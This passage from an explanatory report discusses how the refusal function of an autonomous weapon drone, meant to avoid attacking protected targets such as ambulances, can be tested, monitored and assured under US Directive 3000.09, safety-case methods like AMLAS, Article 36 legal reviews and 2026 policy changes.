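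The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get more input from its operator. The directive doesn't mention protected status as a trigger, although a commander could make "no marked medical vehicles" one of the limits. It also doesn't specify where a munition should go after ending an engagement.

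### Checking the conditions in flight

A miss rate measured in a test applies only under the conditions of that test. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks during the flight whether those conditions still hold. The drone's monitor might measure the light, the distance, the sharpness of the image, the accuracy of the position fix and the age of the no-strike list. Engineers can keep the monitor much simpler than the classifier, which makes it easier to test exhaustively. The monitor should be able to force a refusal but never to permit an attack.

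The monitor can matter as much as the classifier. Suppose 98 per cent of approaches to ambulances take place within the tested conditions, where the drone misses 0.1 per cent. In the remaining 2 per cent, the monitor forces a refusal nine times in ten, and the classifier misses half of the ambulances that get past it. The overall miss rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 0.2\%$$

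which is twice the limit. Half of the misses come from one approach in 500.

More checks mean more false refusals. If ten independent checks each wrongly trigger a refusal 1 per cent of the time, the drone will refuse nearly 10 per cent of lawful targets even if the classifier makes no mistakes. That uses up half of the allowance in the example. A monitor also detects only changes in what it measures, so a new model of ambulance on a bright day will pass every check on light, distance and sharpness even if the classifier does not recognise it.

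### The safety case

A safety case can be used to judge whether this evidence is enough. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this drone attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the marked ambulances it approaches in daylight", and breaks it down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption.

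For learned components, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Their running example is a self-driving car that has to detect people at a crossing. The method has six stages, and the drone's developers could apply them like this:

1. Scope: take the hazards from the analysis of the whole weapon and decide which of them the classifier has to prevent.
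2. Requirements: turn these into measurable limits, such as the miss rate and the range of distances.
3. Data: show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with enough armoured ambulances and dirty emblems.
4. Training: record how the team built and chose the model, and justify the choices.
5. Verification: test the model on images that the development team has never had.
6. Deployment: install the model in the drone, connect the monitor and the abort command, and test everything together.

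Each stage of AMLAS adds part of the argument and its evidence, and a team that finds a problem at one stage returns to an earlier one. AMLAS is mainly for models that finish training before use, so it fits a weapon whose software doesn't change in flight. The people who set the requirement have to decide what miss rate is acceptable, because AMLAS doesn't specify one.

The method is useful mostly because it exposes gaps in the argument. Zero misses in 30,000 approaches is strong evidence for the claim about the classifier, but it does not support the claim that the test data represent field conditions if the army repainted every ambulance before the trial.

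A safety case can mislead because its writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. People may make the same assumption about a refusal function because it exists to protect people. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument. For the drone, the team might point out that every test ambulance came from one army, or that nobody had checked whether the threshold used in the field matched the one used in the trial.

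### What the official reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method of testing or a maximum error rate, and it doesn't oblige states to publish the result. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, the state assesses the weapon's normal use as expected at the time of the review. A lawyer who reviewed the drone could therefore approve it for use only in daylight and on open roads, but would need the test results and an estimate of the local traffic to justify this.

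The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at both points. Before development, the officials verify that the design and the planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they verify that tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that someone will monitor changes in the environment and the data.

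The directive contains no numerical limit. It requires developers to minimise failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets, a point that corresponds to the row on false refusals. One under secretary oversees research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department has at least considered numbers. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI parts of a weapon. For the AI parts, the directive calls for testable requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles, and tests of robustness against whatever design requirements have been set. The strictness of a learned refusal function therefore depends on the people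 who write its requirement.

Counting only unintended engagements can leave another gap. These are roughly uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If planners choose a school from an outdated file and the missile hits it, the weapon has arguably done what they intended, so testers might not count the strike.

The senior review doesn't apply to weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment. The defensive exemption covers weapons like the Patriot, which have a known record of misidentification. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines or software that isn't part of a weapon.

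*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this last boundary is in the wrong place, because software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones can make the decision that matters. The argument also applies to refusal. If a fleet-management program sends a drone a set of coordinates labeled "launcher", testing the drone's own classifier covers only part of the decision.

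### The directive is changing

The January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Anyone relying on a particular clause should check whether a newer text has replaced it.

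The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which they may or may not publish. It defines robustness to include maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". A refusal function should usually hold fire outside those conditions, but a tester could misread the phrase as requiring the system to keep attacking.

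In a letter to the Pentagon, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks that a change would pose to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

Congress was meanwhile drafting its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill, which would write the senior review into law. It would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable because an incident such as a drone nearly attacking an ambulance reveals a weakness without anyone dying. A House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend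 the Pentagon's rules to AI that recommends targets and would require "rapid revalidation". In summer 2026, Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

### Testing again after an update

A software update can make earlier test results invalid. In the dusk-tent example, raising only the threshold, from 0.3 to 0.7, increased missed protections from 6 to 30 in 100.

Under the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense requires further testing after a change to make sure "critical safety features" have not got worse. Testers are to use automated tools and simulation where feasible, and a large enough change may require an operational test of the whole system. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially",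 so it is unclear whether a new threshold would count. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, which is sensible for correcting faults but makes frequent changes more likely.

Repeating the full test after every update is hardly possible. With monthly updates, the three groups of ambulances would need more than 100,000 new approaches a year. Testers can replay old recordings instead, which quickly shows whether the new version fails on cases that the old one got right. But engineers who know the recordings will tune the software to them, and even those who see only a "pass" or "fail" can learn something about the recordings if they run the test often enough.

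Two shortcuts are sounder. An update that only adds refusals, for example by lowering the threshold and changing nothing else, cannot raise the miss rate, so testers can focus on false refusals and the fallback. For other updates, testers can run both versions on new footage and examine only the vehicles that the old version refused and the new one would attack. Any new miss must be among them. If 40 of 10,000 vehicles change in this way, people have to identify only those 40. The footage still has to include enough ambulances for a rare failure to show up.

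### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the 2023 directive, but they can't find out much about how the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Congress gets somewhat more information because, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the defence committees, with the reason and the expected duration. The committees would learn from a waiver report that a weapon had skipped the senior review, but not how often it fails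 to recognise a protected target such as an ambulance.

The Pentagon's operational test office is the closest thing to an outside examiner, because it is independent of the programmes it assesses. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, while the Senate draft would make it responsible for testing autonomous weapons.

Armed forces have a good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew exactly when a drone refuses could exploit this. The numbers of independent approaches, different vehicles and misses in each group are much less sensitive, and anyone could use them to calculate the highest miss rate consistent with the test results. They would still have to trust that the drones in the field run the version that passed, unless inspectors with security clearance could compare the drones' software with a sealed copy of that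 version.
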